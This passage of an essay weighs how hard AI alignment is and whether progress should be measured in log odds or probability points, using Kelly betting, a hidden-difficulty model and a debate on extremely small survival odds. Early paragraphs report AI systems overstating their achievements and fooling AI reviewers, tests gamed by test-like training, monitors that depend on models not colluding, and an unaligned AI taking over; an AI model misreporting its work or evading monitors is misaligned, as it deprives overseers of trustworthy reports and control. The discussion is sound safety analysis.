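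Some researchers have recently moved towards thinking that alignment is easy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of extinction from AI from between 40% and 50% to between 5% and 8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. If extinction is the only failure that counts, one bit of improvement used to be worth 15 to 17 percentage points on his estimates and is now worth 2 to 4. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough and so saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The success curve is flat at both ends, and Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for easing off near the bottom.

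The optimists point out that language models learn to understand human values from their training text. Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can learn from repeated failures, because AI has improved smoothly and no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, described a test in which Anthropic has one AI agent try to provoke bad behavior in a model and a separate model judge the results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, behaved much better on this test than the Claude models released that May. Leike thought the models' awareness of being tested explained only a small part of the improvement.

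Other findings from 2026 make the easy view less convincing. *AI safety at the frontier*, a summary of recent papers, reports that training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can remove bad behavior on the test without reducing it in separate audits. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model extra training on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. After later reasoning training, the two versions scored about the same on realistic tests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that overstated what they had achieved. Some convinced AI reviewers that they had succeeded when they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.

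These results suggest that easily observed problems still need work, but they don't show that alignment is in the hard band. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that most models at the time were fairly well aligned, but that researchers hadn't yet met the main reasons to expect alignment to be hard. People could still check what models were doing, and models that misbehaved were bad at hiding it.

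Hubinger discussed three ways in which training could produce a misaligned system, and recalled the chances he had given in early 2024 that each would be catastrophic:

- Learning to predict text might create a misaligned agent by itself. He had put this at 5–10% and lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models had continued to behave like predictors.
- Later training might favor a misaligned character among the many that a model can imitate. He had put this at 10–15%. Researchers had seen such characters, but only ones that were easy to detect.
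- Training on long tasks, such as running a business, might reward seeking power and resources. He had put this at 20–25% and still considered it the most worrying, because developers had done little of this training so far.

On his 2024 figures, the chance that at least one of these three dangers would be catastrophic was between 32% and 43%, assuming they were independent. Lowering only the probability of the first reduces that to between 29% and 39%, so the good news about learning from text removes little of the total risk.

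One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* was more hopeful, and pointed to simple detectors that were very good at spotting deception in a model researchers had trained to deceive. But it isn't clear that these detectors would work as well on a much more capable system that had learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

Hubinger thought that alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme and was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as P versus NP. The "hard" problem in his title therefore falls mostly in the intermediate band, where a large effort could succeed, and his argument supports work that would score well in probability points. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also thinks that much of the risk depends on effort. Transformer quotes him calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try", and he thinks that international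 coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%.

Researchers disagree about whether the harder part of alignment has begun. Leike wrote that alignment was still "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what models produced. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) suggests that AI has arguably passed the point where human supervision alone can keep it safe, and that alignment has continued to improve because models can monitor one another. This monitoring depends on the models not scheming or colluding. *Returning to ARC* warns that methods for monitoring and controlling AI might all fail at the same time, once people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out. Another method of the same kind would then add few bits in a world where the others fail.

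Good results on today's models are weak evidence against the hard band, levels 8 to 10 of the scale, where methods appear to work until a much more capable system defeats them. If the person in the three-world example thinks the recent good results were twice as likely in the easy world as in either of the others, their credences change from 30%, 30% and 40% to about 46%, 23% and 31%, and overall survival rises from 43.5% to 55.4%. One bit in every world would then add 5.0 points instead of 5.8, and 77% of the gain would still come from the intermediate world.

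## Whether log odds can be the goal itself

Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2022 post took log odds to be a new goal as well as a unit. One of them wrote that a pessimist could avoid giving up by changing their psychology, beliefs or goals. This reader thought Yudkowsky was proposing the last, replacing the goal "humanity survives this century" with raising the log odds that it does. A goal has to do more than a unit, because people use it to choose between gambles and to decide how much of something else to sacrifice for it.

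### The lottery objection

A commenter on the post objected that log odds give inconsistent verdicts on lotteries. Suppose humanity can have a sure 0.5% chance of survival, or can toss a fair coin that leaves it with a 1% chance on heads and a 0.1% chance on tails. Before the toss, the coin offers

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55%

Suppose a coin toss sets the probability at 1% on heads and 0.1% on tails. The overall probability is 0.55%, which is higher than a sure 0.5% in both points and log odds. But the ranking reverses if we convert each outcome to log odds first and then average. Heads gives −6.63 bits and tails gives −9.96, for an average of −8.30, which is equivalent to a sure 0.32%. The sure 0.5% is higher, at −7.64 bits.

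The coin and humanity's prospects are the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether the conversion to log odds came before or after the toss. Anyone who averages log odds therefore has to decide which uncertainties to settle first. The commenter asked, for example, whether uncertainty about logic should count in the same way as uncertainty about a quantum event. If every uncertainty is settled first, survival has a probability of either 1 or 0, so its log odds are plus or minus infinity and their average is undefined.

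Averaging log odds doesn't always penalise a gamble. The table compares even lotteries with the sure probability that has the same average log odds:

| Even lottery between | Overall survival probability | Sure probability with the same average log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | 0.32% |
| 10% and 40% | 25% | 21.4% |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% and 90% | 75% | 78.6% |
| 99% and 99.9% | 99.45% | 99.68% |
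| 50% and 100% | 75% | 100% |

Spreading two probabilities apart around the same mean lowers the average of their log odds if both are below 50% and raises it if both are above 50%. A pessimist who averages log odds is therefore averse to risk, while an optimist seeks it. For example, the optimist would take an even lottery between 99% and 99.9% over a sure 99.6%, although the sure 99.6% is safer.

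The last row is the most damaging to using log odds as the goal. Certain survival has infinite log odds, so any chance of achieving it outweighs any finite log odds. For example, a gamble might have a one-in-a-million chance of making survival certain and otherwise leave the probability of survival at 0.1%. Its average log odds are infinite, so it ranks above a guaranteed 99.9% chance of survival.

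### Independence

The commenter described log odds as "non-VNM", after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, that person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition, continuity, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. The infinite score breaks this condition because, when A is certain survival, every mixture that includes A beats B.

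Another condition is independence. If someone prefers A to B, they must also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability q and C otherwise to a gamble that gives B with probability q and C otherwise. The chance of C is the same in both gambles, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

When survival and failure are the only outcomes that matter, these conditions require us to value gambles in proportion to the probability of survival. Ranking gambles by the log odds of overall survival gives the same order, so it does no harm. But trading bits against another good at a fixed rate causes problems.

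Suppose a donor will pay up to $1 million for one bit, a doubling of the odds of survival, whatever the starting probability. A fair coin toss will set humanity's chance of survival at 98% on heads or 0.1% on tails. On tails, the donor can then double the odds for $100,000, and will do so because the price is a tenth of what a bit is worth to them. Before the toss, though, a promise to pay on tails raises the overall chance of survival only from 49.05% to 49.10%. That is 0.003 bits, worth about $2,900 to the donor, against an expected cost of $50,000. The donor therefore refuses to make the promise before the toss, but wants to pay if the coin lands tails.

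*On expected utility, part 2* describes how to profit from a reversal like this by charging someone to swap one lottery ticket for another, then charging them again to swap back after a coin lands. If the donor begins with a binding contract to pay on tails, they will pay a dollar to cancel it before the toss. If the coin lands tails, they will pay another dollar to restore it, leaving them with the original contract and two dollars less. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* calls such behavior a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy does strictly better. Here the donor could have kept the contract and both dollars.

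The theorem itself doesn't imply that people who violate its conditions will lose money, and the donor can avoid a loss by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it. But under that plan, oddly, the amount they would pay to help humanity after tails depends on what would have happened after heads. If heads meant a 98% chance of survival, they would promise at most about $5,800 for the doubling on tails. If heads meant certain doom, they would promise up to $2 million for the same doubling.

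A donor who pays a fixed price per probability point doesn't have this problem. If the coin lands tails, doubling the odds adds 0.1 points. Before the toss, the expected gain and the expected cost are both half what they are after tails, so the donor makes the same decision at either time.

### Avoiding useful information

The commenter also noticed that someone who averages log odds may not want to learn how likely survival is. Suppose they give even odds to survival chances of 1% and 0.1%. Their overall estimate is 0.55%, which is a log odds score of −7.50 bits. If a free test would reveal which chance is correct, their score after the test would average −8.30 bits. The test doesn't change humanity's chances, but it lowers their average score by 0.80 bits.

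They might even reject a test that would help. Suppose that knowing the answer lets researchers choose better methods and raises the chance of survival by half in either case, from 1% to 1.5% or from 0.1% to 0.15%. The overall chance of survival rises from 0.55% to 0.825%. But the average score after the test is −7.71 bits, below the −7.50 bits without it, so they would reject it.

This would be a bad habit in alignment research, where much of the work is finding out whether a method will keep working on more capable systems. A pessimist would avoid the experiments that distinguish a difficult problem from a nearly impossible one. An optimist would overvalue information instead. If the chance of survival is equally likely to be 99% or 99.9%, learning which it is appears to add 0.80 bits, so the optimist would pay for a test even if nobody could act on the result.

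Measured in probability points, a test that changes nothing has no value, and a test that raises the overall probability of survival from 0.55% to 0.825% is worth 0.275 points.

### The reply from repeated bets

Yudkowsky answered that playing for log odds can be a good policy over a short period, for the same reason that gamblers stake only a fraction of their bankroll. The standard rule for choosing the fraction comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, in 1956. As *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* explains, Kelly maximised the geometric rate of return instead of the expected value. If a bet doubles the stake with probability w and loses it otherwise, staking a fraction f of the bankroll each time multiplies it, over a long run, by a typical factor per round of

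(1 + f)^w × (1 − f)^(1−w)

In repeated even-money bets, the expected logarithm of a gambler's bankroll is largest when the fraction staked is f = 2w − 1, where w is the chance of winning. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of the bankroll, which then grows by about 2% per round. Staking everything gives an expected growth of 20% per round, but after ten rounds the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

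*Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* shows where the logarithm comes from. In its example, a player starts with $100 and bets on 100 flips of a fair coin, where heads returns three times the stake. The Kelly argument assumes that exactly 50 flips land heads. The best fraction of the bankroll to bet on each flip is then a quarter, which would turn $100 into about $36,000. Each win or loss multiplies the bankroll, so the logarithms of these multipliers add up, and the player with the highest total over a typical run ends up richest.

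But betting repeatedly doesn't force anyone to care about the logarithm of money. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* imagines Bob, who maximises his expected winnings and keeps playing until he goes broke. He would almost certainly have ended up with more by following the Kelly rule, but he never thinks his strategy was foolish, because the tiny chance of an enormous fortune was worth it to him. The Kelly rule is therefore bad advice for someone whose real goal is to maximise the expected amount of money.

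Unlike money, the probability of survival has a ceiling of 100%. This is why Yudkowsky's analogy can work for someone whose goal is probability. He gave three conditions. People must expect further chances to gain log odds. They must not expect later chances to gain a lump of probability, which would be available however low the odds had fallen. And the gains must eventually reach the part of the curve where returns diminish.

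Suppose survival is 0.1% likely and a risky project has a 51% chance of doubling the odds and a 49% chance of destroying all hope. If nothing else will ever help, the project raises the overall chance to 0.102%, so someone who wants humanity to survive should accept it. Now suppose that nine more bits are sure to follow, provided that any hope remains:

| | No later bits | Nine later bits |
|---|---|---|
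| Refuse the risky project | 0.1% | 33.9% |
| Accept it | 0.102% | 25.8% |

With nine bits to come, refusing is much better. Refusing becomes the better choice between four and five later bits. Both columns measure survival probability, so this caution comes from the shape of the curve relating log odds to probability and doesn't require log odds as a goal. After nine bits, another doubling of the odds raises survival only from 33.9% to 50.6%, which isn't enough to justify a 49% risk of losing everything.

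Someone who averaged log odds would refuse the project in both columns, because the branch with no chance of success scores minus infinity. Refusing is right when many chances remain but wrong when this is the last one. The logarithm is a good guide only while the conditions hold, and they may not. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* suggests that returns to AI safety spending diminish steeply, with the second $100 million of research buying much less than the first. If so, later gains might be too small to justify turning down a risky chance now.

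### Ten bits from 0.1%

The same curve explains how a nearly worthless first step can belong to a valuable whole. Here are ten successive bits from a starting point of 0.1%:

| Bit | Survival before and after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10% to 0.20% | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.20% to 0.40% | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.40% to 0.79% | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.79% to 1.58% | 0.78 |
| Fifth | 1.58% to 3.10% | 1.5 |
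| Sixth | 3.10% to 6.02% | 2.9 |
| Seventh | 6.02% to 11.4% | 5.3 |
| Eighth | 11.4% to 20.4% | 9.0 |
| Ninth | 20.4% to 33.9% | 13.5 |
| Tenth | 33.9% to 50.6% | 16.7 |

The first bit adds 0.1 points and the tenth adds nearly 17, but the difference comes entirely from their order. With only the other nine bits, the probability of survival would be 33.9% instead of 50.6%, so the first bit is also worth 16.7 points if the other nine are added, and only 0.1 if none of them are.

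One commenter on the post gave an example of this kind of early step. Electing a "rationalist president" wouldn't solve alignment, the commenter wrote, but it would make "letters from Einstein" more likely to work. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him that a nuclear bomb might be possible. A warning like that and a president willing to act on it are each of little use without the other.

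There are several ways to share the credit for the 50.5 points among ten projects that add one bit each. Crediting each project with what it added when it arrived gives the last one 168 times as much as the first, only because it arrived last. Crediting each with what humanity would lose without it gives each 16.7 points, but these add up to 167, more than three times the total gain. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a project's contribution over every order in which the projects could have arrived. It gives each project 5.05 points, and these shares add up to the total gain.

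Dividing the total in proportion to bits also gives 5.05 points each. When projects differ in size, this method has the advantage that one project's share does not change if another splits up. Suppose there are only two projects, one adding nine bits and the other adding one. The smaller project's Shapley value is 8.4 points. If the larger project splits into nine one-bit projects, the smaller one's Shapley value falls to 5.05 points, though the work is the same. Its share by bits is 5.05 points in both cases. Bits are therefore convenient for dividing credit after the fact, but a funder deciding whether to pay for a project still has to ask how much it would raise the chance of survival, given what others will probably do.

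### Whether the estimate already includes the gains

The commenter who raised the lottery objection wasn't fully satisfied by the Kelly analogy. The commenter replied that someone who really expected to keep gaining log odds should raise their probability of survival at once. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the principle that today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A starting figure of 0.1% therefore already includes any bits that a person expects others to add.

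Conservation of expected evidence is easy to misuse. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes how its author relied on a wrong version of it for some time. The principle holds for probabilities but not for log odds. If a pessimist has consistent beliefs and all their possible future estimates are below 50%, they should expect new information to lower their log odds on average, even though they expect no average change in the probability. This is because, below 50%, a drop in probability lowers log odds by more than an equal rise increases them.

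When the principle is applied to probabilities, someone who puts survival at 0.1% can give at most about a one in 500 chance to ever raising that estimate by ten bits, to 50.6%. A higher chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

A small chance that others will follow doesn't make an early bit valuable either. Suppose the whole 0.1% chance of survival comes from a 0.3% chance that other people's work raises survival to 33.9%, with no hope otherwise. One more bit would add 16.7 points if that work happens, which multiplied by 0.3% is only 0.05 points, half of what the table gives for the first bit. More generally, one bit can at most double a survival probability, so it never adds more than the probability already there. This is true in every possible future, so on average a bit can't add more than the overall survival probability. Someone who puts survival at 0.1% therefore can't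 value a bit at more than 0.1 points, whatever they imagine others doing later.

The commenter allowed that a model based on physical causes might not update in this way, because the argument is so abstract. One way to understand this is to separate the effect of the work from changes in the estimate. Suppose ten one-bit projects are under way and the 0.1% estimate already includes their effect. Cancelling all ten would reduce the chance of survival to about one in a million. Each project adds a bit compared with not doing it, and the gains add up, even though the estimate never rises above 0.1%. But together they only raise the chance from one in a million to 0.1%, which is still below the steep part of the curve.

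But a programme large enough to supply all ten bits itself would be mistaken to reject its first project for adding only 0.1 points on its own, because that project is part of a plan worth 50.5 points.

### A unit and a utility function

Another commenter resolved most of the dispute by distinguishing between measuring something in a unit and valuing every unit equally. People measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. Similarly, Yudkowsky can measure dignity in bits without holding that a bit is equally valuable at 0.1% and at 50%. The lottery objection refutes only the view that a bit is equally valuable at every probability.

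In his own answer in the thread, he took the safe side of this distinction, writing, "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities." In the short term, he said, people chase gains in log odds that can add up, at least until they leave the "basement", the nearly flat bottom of the curve. He thought much of the benefit of adopting an emotional stance comes from correctly translating a good long-term plan into something that feels rewarding now.

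The commenter behind the lottery objection compared this to WalkSAT, an algorithm for finding a solution that satisfies a long list of constraints. It changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated constraints. A set of values that violates even one constraint is not a solution, but the algorithm uses the count to guide its changes. Similarly, developers who train AI systems to play games sometimes reward a system for finding a key or clearing a level, when the real aim is to finish the game. Such a reward can mislead if the system learns to collect keys and never finishes. Bits can also mislead when a project gains them while gambling away later chances, or when a pessimist avoids a useful test because the result might lower the score.

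Someone could still value gains in log odds for their own sake. They might think it a real achievement for humanity to have had a 1% chance of survival instead of 0.1%, even if it then dies out. This view can be made coherent by measuring the odds on a fixed date and valuing the result alongside survival itself. But it means giving up some chance of survival to improve the odds recorded on that date, and sometimes keeping people ignorant until the date has passed. Bensinger described Yudkowsky's aim as keeping people working for survival, which doesn't require a second goal.

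Log odds, measured in bits, remain useful for describing progress and sharing credit, and as a rule of thumb when gains multiply and more chances lie ahead. Overall survival probability is the right measure for choosing between gambles, deciding how much to spend on a project and judging whether a test is worth running. A pessimist can then report that a project added a full bit in a world where alignment is hard, but has to justify its cost by the gain in overall survival probability, which was 0.1 points or less.

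## Uncertainty about difficulty and outcomes that are already settled

Two people can both put the overall survival probability at 50% and mean different things. One thinks the outcome could still go either way, while the other thinks it is already close to settled but doesn't know which way. The first has much more reason to expect another research project to make a difference.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a city council about to vote on a bill. In one scenario, the members are undecided and will rely on their own judgment and what constituents tell them. In the other, you suspect that the mayor has already taken a firm position that most members will follow, but you don't know whether the mayor supports the bill. You might give the bill even odds in both scenarios, yet lobbying a few members looks much more useful in the first.

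The idea applies to a whole civilisation if we imagine running many copies of today's world, with starting conditions that differ in ways nobody would notice. The underlying chance of survival is the share of copies that survive. If the outcome is a toss-up, about half of them survive. If it is nearly settled, either almost all of them survive or almost none do, and someone who puts the chance at 50% is averaging over what they think that share might be.

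A draft post, *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, makes the same split with a coin that may be biased. After seeing three heads, someone might put the chance of another head at 80%. That figure combines uncertainty about the coin with uncertainty about the next flip. The post advises keeping the whole distribution over possible biases, because you can't work out how to update after another flip from the 80% alone. People choosing alignment projects also need the whole distribution, because it affects how much their work can raise the average.

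### The hidden-difficulty model

Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato turned this intuition into a model, starting from a note by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Let p be the underlying chance of success, B the log odds of success by default, and E the effort people add beyond what we already expect. Each unit of effort adds α to the natural log odds:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(B + αE)))

One more unit of effort therefore raises the chance at a rate of

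dp/dE = αp(1−p)

Forethought calls this rate movability. It differs from tractability, which in a common framework for comparing problems means the share of the remaining problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% and raising it from 98% to 99% both halve the chance of failure, so they are equally tractable if they take the same effort. The first has higher movability, though, because it adds ten times as many probability points.

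We don't know p, so we have to average the movability over the values we think possible. Write p̄ for the average of p. If α is the same in every world, we only need the average of p(1−p):

average of p(1−p) = p̄ − average of p²

The variance of p is the average of p² minus p̄², so the average of p² equals p̄² + Var(p). Substituting this gives

expected movability = α[p̄(1−p̄) − Var(p)]

For a given overall survival probability, movability is highest when we know the underlying chance p exactly, because the variance is then zero. It falls as our beliefs about p spread out, and reaches zero when we are sure that p is either 0 or 1. *Is flourishing predetermined?*, a short summary of the model, uses an overall chance of 10% as its example. If p is known to be 10%, movability is 0.09α. If there is a 90% chance that we are doomed and a 10% chance that success is guaranteed, movability is zero.

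Several kinds of belief give an overall survival probability of 50%:

| Belief about the underlying chance | Expected movability | Share of the movability at a known 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50% | 0.25α | 100% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100% | 0.167α | 67% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.125α | 50% |
| Natural log odds spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 0.05α | 20% |
| Equally likely to be 1% or 99% | 0.0099α | 4% |
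| Certain to be 0% or 100%, with equal credence | 0 | 0% |

The Jeffreys prior is a standard starting point for someone who knows almost nothing about a probability. Forethought prefers it to an even spread over probabilities. An even spread would make a chance below 1 in 10,000 a thousand times less plausible than a chance between 45% and 55%. The Jeffreys prior puts about 14% of the credence below a 5% chance and another 14% above 95%, yet it only halves movability. Forethought was struck by how small such reductions are, even for beliefs that look strongly polarised.

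The person from the earlier three-world example gives credences of 30%, 30% and 40% to survival chances of 95%, 50% and 0.1%. Their overall survival probability is 43.5%, so a known chance of that size would give

0.435 × 0.565 = 0.246

in units of α. The variance of their beliefs is 0.156, which leaves 0.090. Expected movability is therefore about 36% of what it would be if they knew that the chance was 43.5%. The earlier figures for a full bit, 5.8 points against 17.1, give a similar ratio.

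### How large the penalty is in practice

Forethought built the model to study flourishing, meaning that a surviving civilisation reaches a mostly great future. Forethought's best guess puts most of the credence on an underlying chance of flourishing close to zero, about 10% on chances between 10% and 95%, and a little near certainty. This spread makes expected movability about 60% lower than it would be if the chance were known to equal the average.

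Those beliefs are less polarised than they would otherwise be because our civilisation seems to be in a middling position. The world isn't on an obvious path to a total breakdown of cooperation or a narrowly prescriptive world government, but it isn't notably cautious and wise either. Forethought takes this as a sign that whether we flourish is less settled than it is for a typical civilisation at our stage.

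Forethought applies a smaller penalty to survival because it thinks we know more about the chance of survival. Near misses with nuclear weapons suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, and it isn't hard to imagine humanity surviving, for example by letting most technology stall near its current level. After both penalties, Forethought finds that survival work looks about twice as good relative to flourishing work as it did before. So if flourishing work keeps 40% of its movability, survival work must keep roughly 80%.

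This argument covers every threat to survival, though, and is weaker for alignment. We learn little from a nuclear near miss about whether training methods will keep working on much more capable AI. The person in the three-world example loses 64% of expected movability, close to Forethought's penalty for flourishing. Someone with similar beliefs shouldn't apply the smaller penalty for survival to alignment work.

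All these penalties assume that α doesn't depend on p. Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems and can vary within one, in which case the formula doesn't hold in general. We would then have to calculate αp(1−p) in each world before averaging. In the three-world example, 84% of expected movability comes from the intermediate world. If a unit of work adds twice as much log odds there as elsewhere, expected movability rises from 36% to 67% of the benchmark (still calculated with the original α). If it adds half as much there, the figure falls to 21%.

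The council vote shows why α might vary. A letter from a constituent may sway an undecided member but not one who will follow the mayor. Lobbying members would then change the log odds less in the scenario where the result is nearly settled, so the model would underestimate the penalty. Persuading the mayor could have a much larger effect in that scenario than in the other. The penalty therefore depends on the kind of work as well as on how polarised one's beliefs are.

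Averaging α and p(1−p) separately and then multiplying the averages can give a badly misleading result. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this kind of error with a coin toss that decides which of two puzzles goes into a box. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about 50%, so multiplying them gives a value of about $250 for an attempt. An attempt is actually worth about $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle you almost certainly can't solve.

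### Settled outcomes that effort can still change

An outcome can be fixed, given what people will do, and still depend on what they do. The hidden-difficulty model, taken literally, implies otherwise. In a fully deterministic universe, every outcome has an underlying chance of 0 or 1, so movability would be zero for everything, including whether you survive crossing a road. But people who look before they cross get hit less often.

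In Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, spending less than a problem's unknown difficulty achieves nothing. Given the work people are going to do, the chance of survival in each possible world is therefore already 0 or 1. Doubling the work would still save the worlds where current plans fall short by less than a factor of two. In the earlier example, that would add about 5 percentage points to the overall probability of survival.

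The two models differ because the logistic curve puts every world with a chance of exactly zero infinitely far from success. A world that is 10% short of the necessary work and one that is short by a factor of a million both have log odds of minus infinity. The threshold model places them at different distances from success because it measures distance in work.

In the threshold model, too, work that looks decisive on a person's best guess has a smaller expected benefit once they account for uncertainty. *Beware point estimates* describes people who estimate that the world is slightly short of solving a problem and expect one focused push to make the whole difference. If they were certain of that estimate, a push that doubled the total work would be worth 100 points. With difficulty spread over six orders of magnitude, it would be worth 5 points, and over twelve, 2.5. Ignoring uncertainty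 can also make people undervalue work. If someone's best guess is that even a great push would fail, and they treat that guess as certain, they will value the push at zero when it might be worth several points.

The post recommends that people adopt "moderate fatalism" about big problems of unknown difficulty. That means thinking they probably won't make the difference, but working anyway if the small increase in the chance of success justifies the effort. The hidden-difficulty model supports the same attitude, as long as a person gives some credence to worlds where the outcome isn't already settled.

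### Whether survival could be as unlikely as 2^−75

In 2024 Nate Soares of MIRI argued with two other researchers about a far more extreme case. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) had proposed that future humans who solve alignment could simulate worlds like ours and reward any AI that takes over a simulated world but spares its people. A misaligned AI in our world might then spare us in case it was in a simulation. Whether this could work depends partly on how common it is for humans to solve alignment.

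Soares thought they might be far too rare. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches, each with a weight that serves as its physical probability. He wrote that giving humanity a 20% chance is different from thinking that 20% of the branches starting from here succeed. He suspected that success or failure was "grossly overdetermined". If survival needed 75 quantum events with even odds to all go the right way, its physical probability would be 2^−75, or about one in 40 billion trillion.

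He chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which the survivors couldn't obtain a single star for the losers, even by trading away everything in their universe. It wasn't an estimate of humanity's prospects. He also gave an example of how such odds could fit with ordinary uncertainty. Someone might be 50/50 between two views of computer science, one in which civilisation can bumble its way to aligned AI and one in which it is nowhere near able to. Learning which view is right would move that person's estimate of success close to 100% or 0%.

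Matolcsi doubted that the world was so orderly, because many accidents could affect whether people solve alignment. A nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip production, for instance. He also argued that such odds would make Soares's own work pointless:

1. Small quantum events decided whether Soares was born or his parents had a different child.
2. Suppose that all the quantum events of the past 50 years together could change the probability of solving alignment by at most 2^−75.
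3. The difference between a world with Soares's work and one without it then can't be larger than 2^−75 either.
4. Buying bednets to protect people from malaria would do more good.

Soares agreed that over 50 years quantum events could change which people are born, and said that odds like 2^−75 were much more plausible over a few years than over decades. Matolcsi thought this made little difference, because illnesses and scandals also depend on chance, and within a single year they change how much work people get done.

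Ryan Greenblatt supposed that the probability of AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed, and that a single quantum event about 35 years earlier could have decided whether someone as useful was born. One such event could then change the risk by one in 10 billion, which is far more than 2^−75. Over the last ten years, a few events might have spared Soares an illness and given him an extra week of work. If his career lasts 20 years, that week would reduce the risk by about one in 10 trillion, which is still far more than 2^−75.

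Greenblatt called his argument messy because it averages over facts about computer science that nobody knows. Suppose Soares's work changes the chance of survival by one in 100 million in the 1% of possible worlds where the outcome is still open, and by practically nothing in the other 99%, where the physical probability of survival could be 2^−75. On average, the work changes the chance by one in 10 billion, as Greenblatt assumed. Matolcsi's limit applies within each world, but it applies to the average only if the outcome is equally settled in every world.

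Soares answered Matolcsi's objection by asking whether you would give up in a deterministic universe merely because its fate was determined, if you didn't know whether it would survive. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a fixed outcome makes effort useless, but Matolcsi's point was about how much the work could change. Not knowing the outcome is no reason to do the work if it would make no difference in any world one thinks possible.

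Later in the exchange, Soares agreed that in some worlds he considered plausible, the physical chance of survival from now on was well above 2^−75. He also agreed that his choices get their meaning from the worlds where they affect the probability of survival. He still guessed that in the worlds where Earth is utterly doomed, saving it would take more than 75 lucky quantum events. He and Matolcsi can therefore both be right. The work may be almost worthless in most worlds and still worth doing, if the person doing it has enough credence in worlds where it would help.

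Another participant in the discussion compared alignment work to voting, which people can think worthwhile even if one vote won't decide the election. A large group may succeed where one person can't, but if a world needs 75 more bits, the whole field would have to supply them.

### Which probability belongs in the log odds

Decisions should be based on the probability a reasonable person would assign on the available evidence. Bostrom takes this view in *Existential Risk*, where he gives the example of an empty cave that is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. His 2002 paper used the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considered this a real risk given what people knew at the time, although it later turned out to be physically impossible.

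A project should therefore be judged by the log odds of the overall survival probability, with all the uncertainty about difficulty included. As the three-world example showed, a project that adds one bit in every world can add much less than one bit to the overall log odds.

How much less depends on how settled a person thinks the outcome is. The table compares three people who all put overall survival at 50% and agree that a project adds exactly one bit in every world they think possible:

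| Belief about the underlying chance | Gain in overall points | Gain in log odds of overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50% | 16.7 | 1 bit |
| 1% credence that it is 50%, otherwise evenly split between 2^−75 and 1 − 2^−75 | 0.17 | 0.01 bits |
| Evenly split between 2^−75 and 1 − 2^−75 | 2 × 10^−21 | 10^−22 bits |

Adding one bit directly to the overall estimate would give a gain of 16.7 points in all three rows. In the second row, that is a hundred times the correct gain of 0.17 points. A gain of 0.17 points would still save about 13 million of the 8 billion people alive today, in expectation. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% credence in an open outcome, so it would barely change if the lost worlds had a survival chance of one in a billion instead of 2^−75.

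In a world with a survival chance of 2^−75, one more bit reduces the number of lucky coincidences needed from 75 to 74. This doubles the odds, and a person could count it as progress towards a solution, but it would take 74 more doublings to bring the chance to about 50%. If the chance is exactly zero, bits can't measure progress.

Even a less extreme figure for a hard world can hide the same ambiguity. A pessimist who puts survival at 0.1% might have any of these beliefs:

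| Where the 0.1% comes from | Survival after one bit wherever survival is neither impossible nor certain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying chance is 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| One in 500 credence in a toss-up, otherwise no chance | 0.133% | 0.033 |
| One in 1,000 credence that survival is certain, otherwise no chance | 0.1% | 0 |

The project is worth 1,000 microdooms in the first row, about 333 in the second, and nothing in the third. In that last case, the pessimist should look for work that could give a lost world some chance of a good outcome, or spend the money on something else.

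## Choosing which worlds to work for without assuming they are real

Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that we live in a world where the outcome is a toss-up, and that every other possible world is lost. For this pessimist, all the value of alignment work comes from the toss-up world, and it may be tempting to plan as if that world were the real one.

### Bumpers, waterfalls and tightropes

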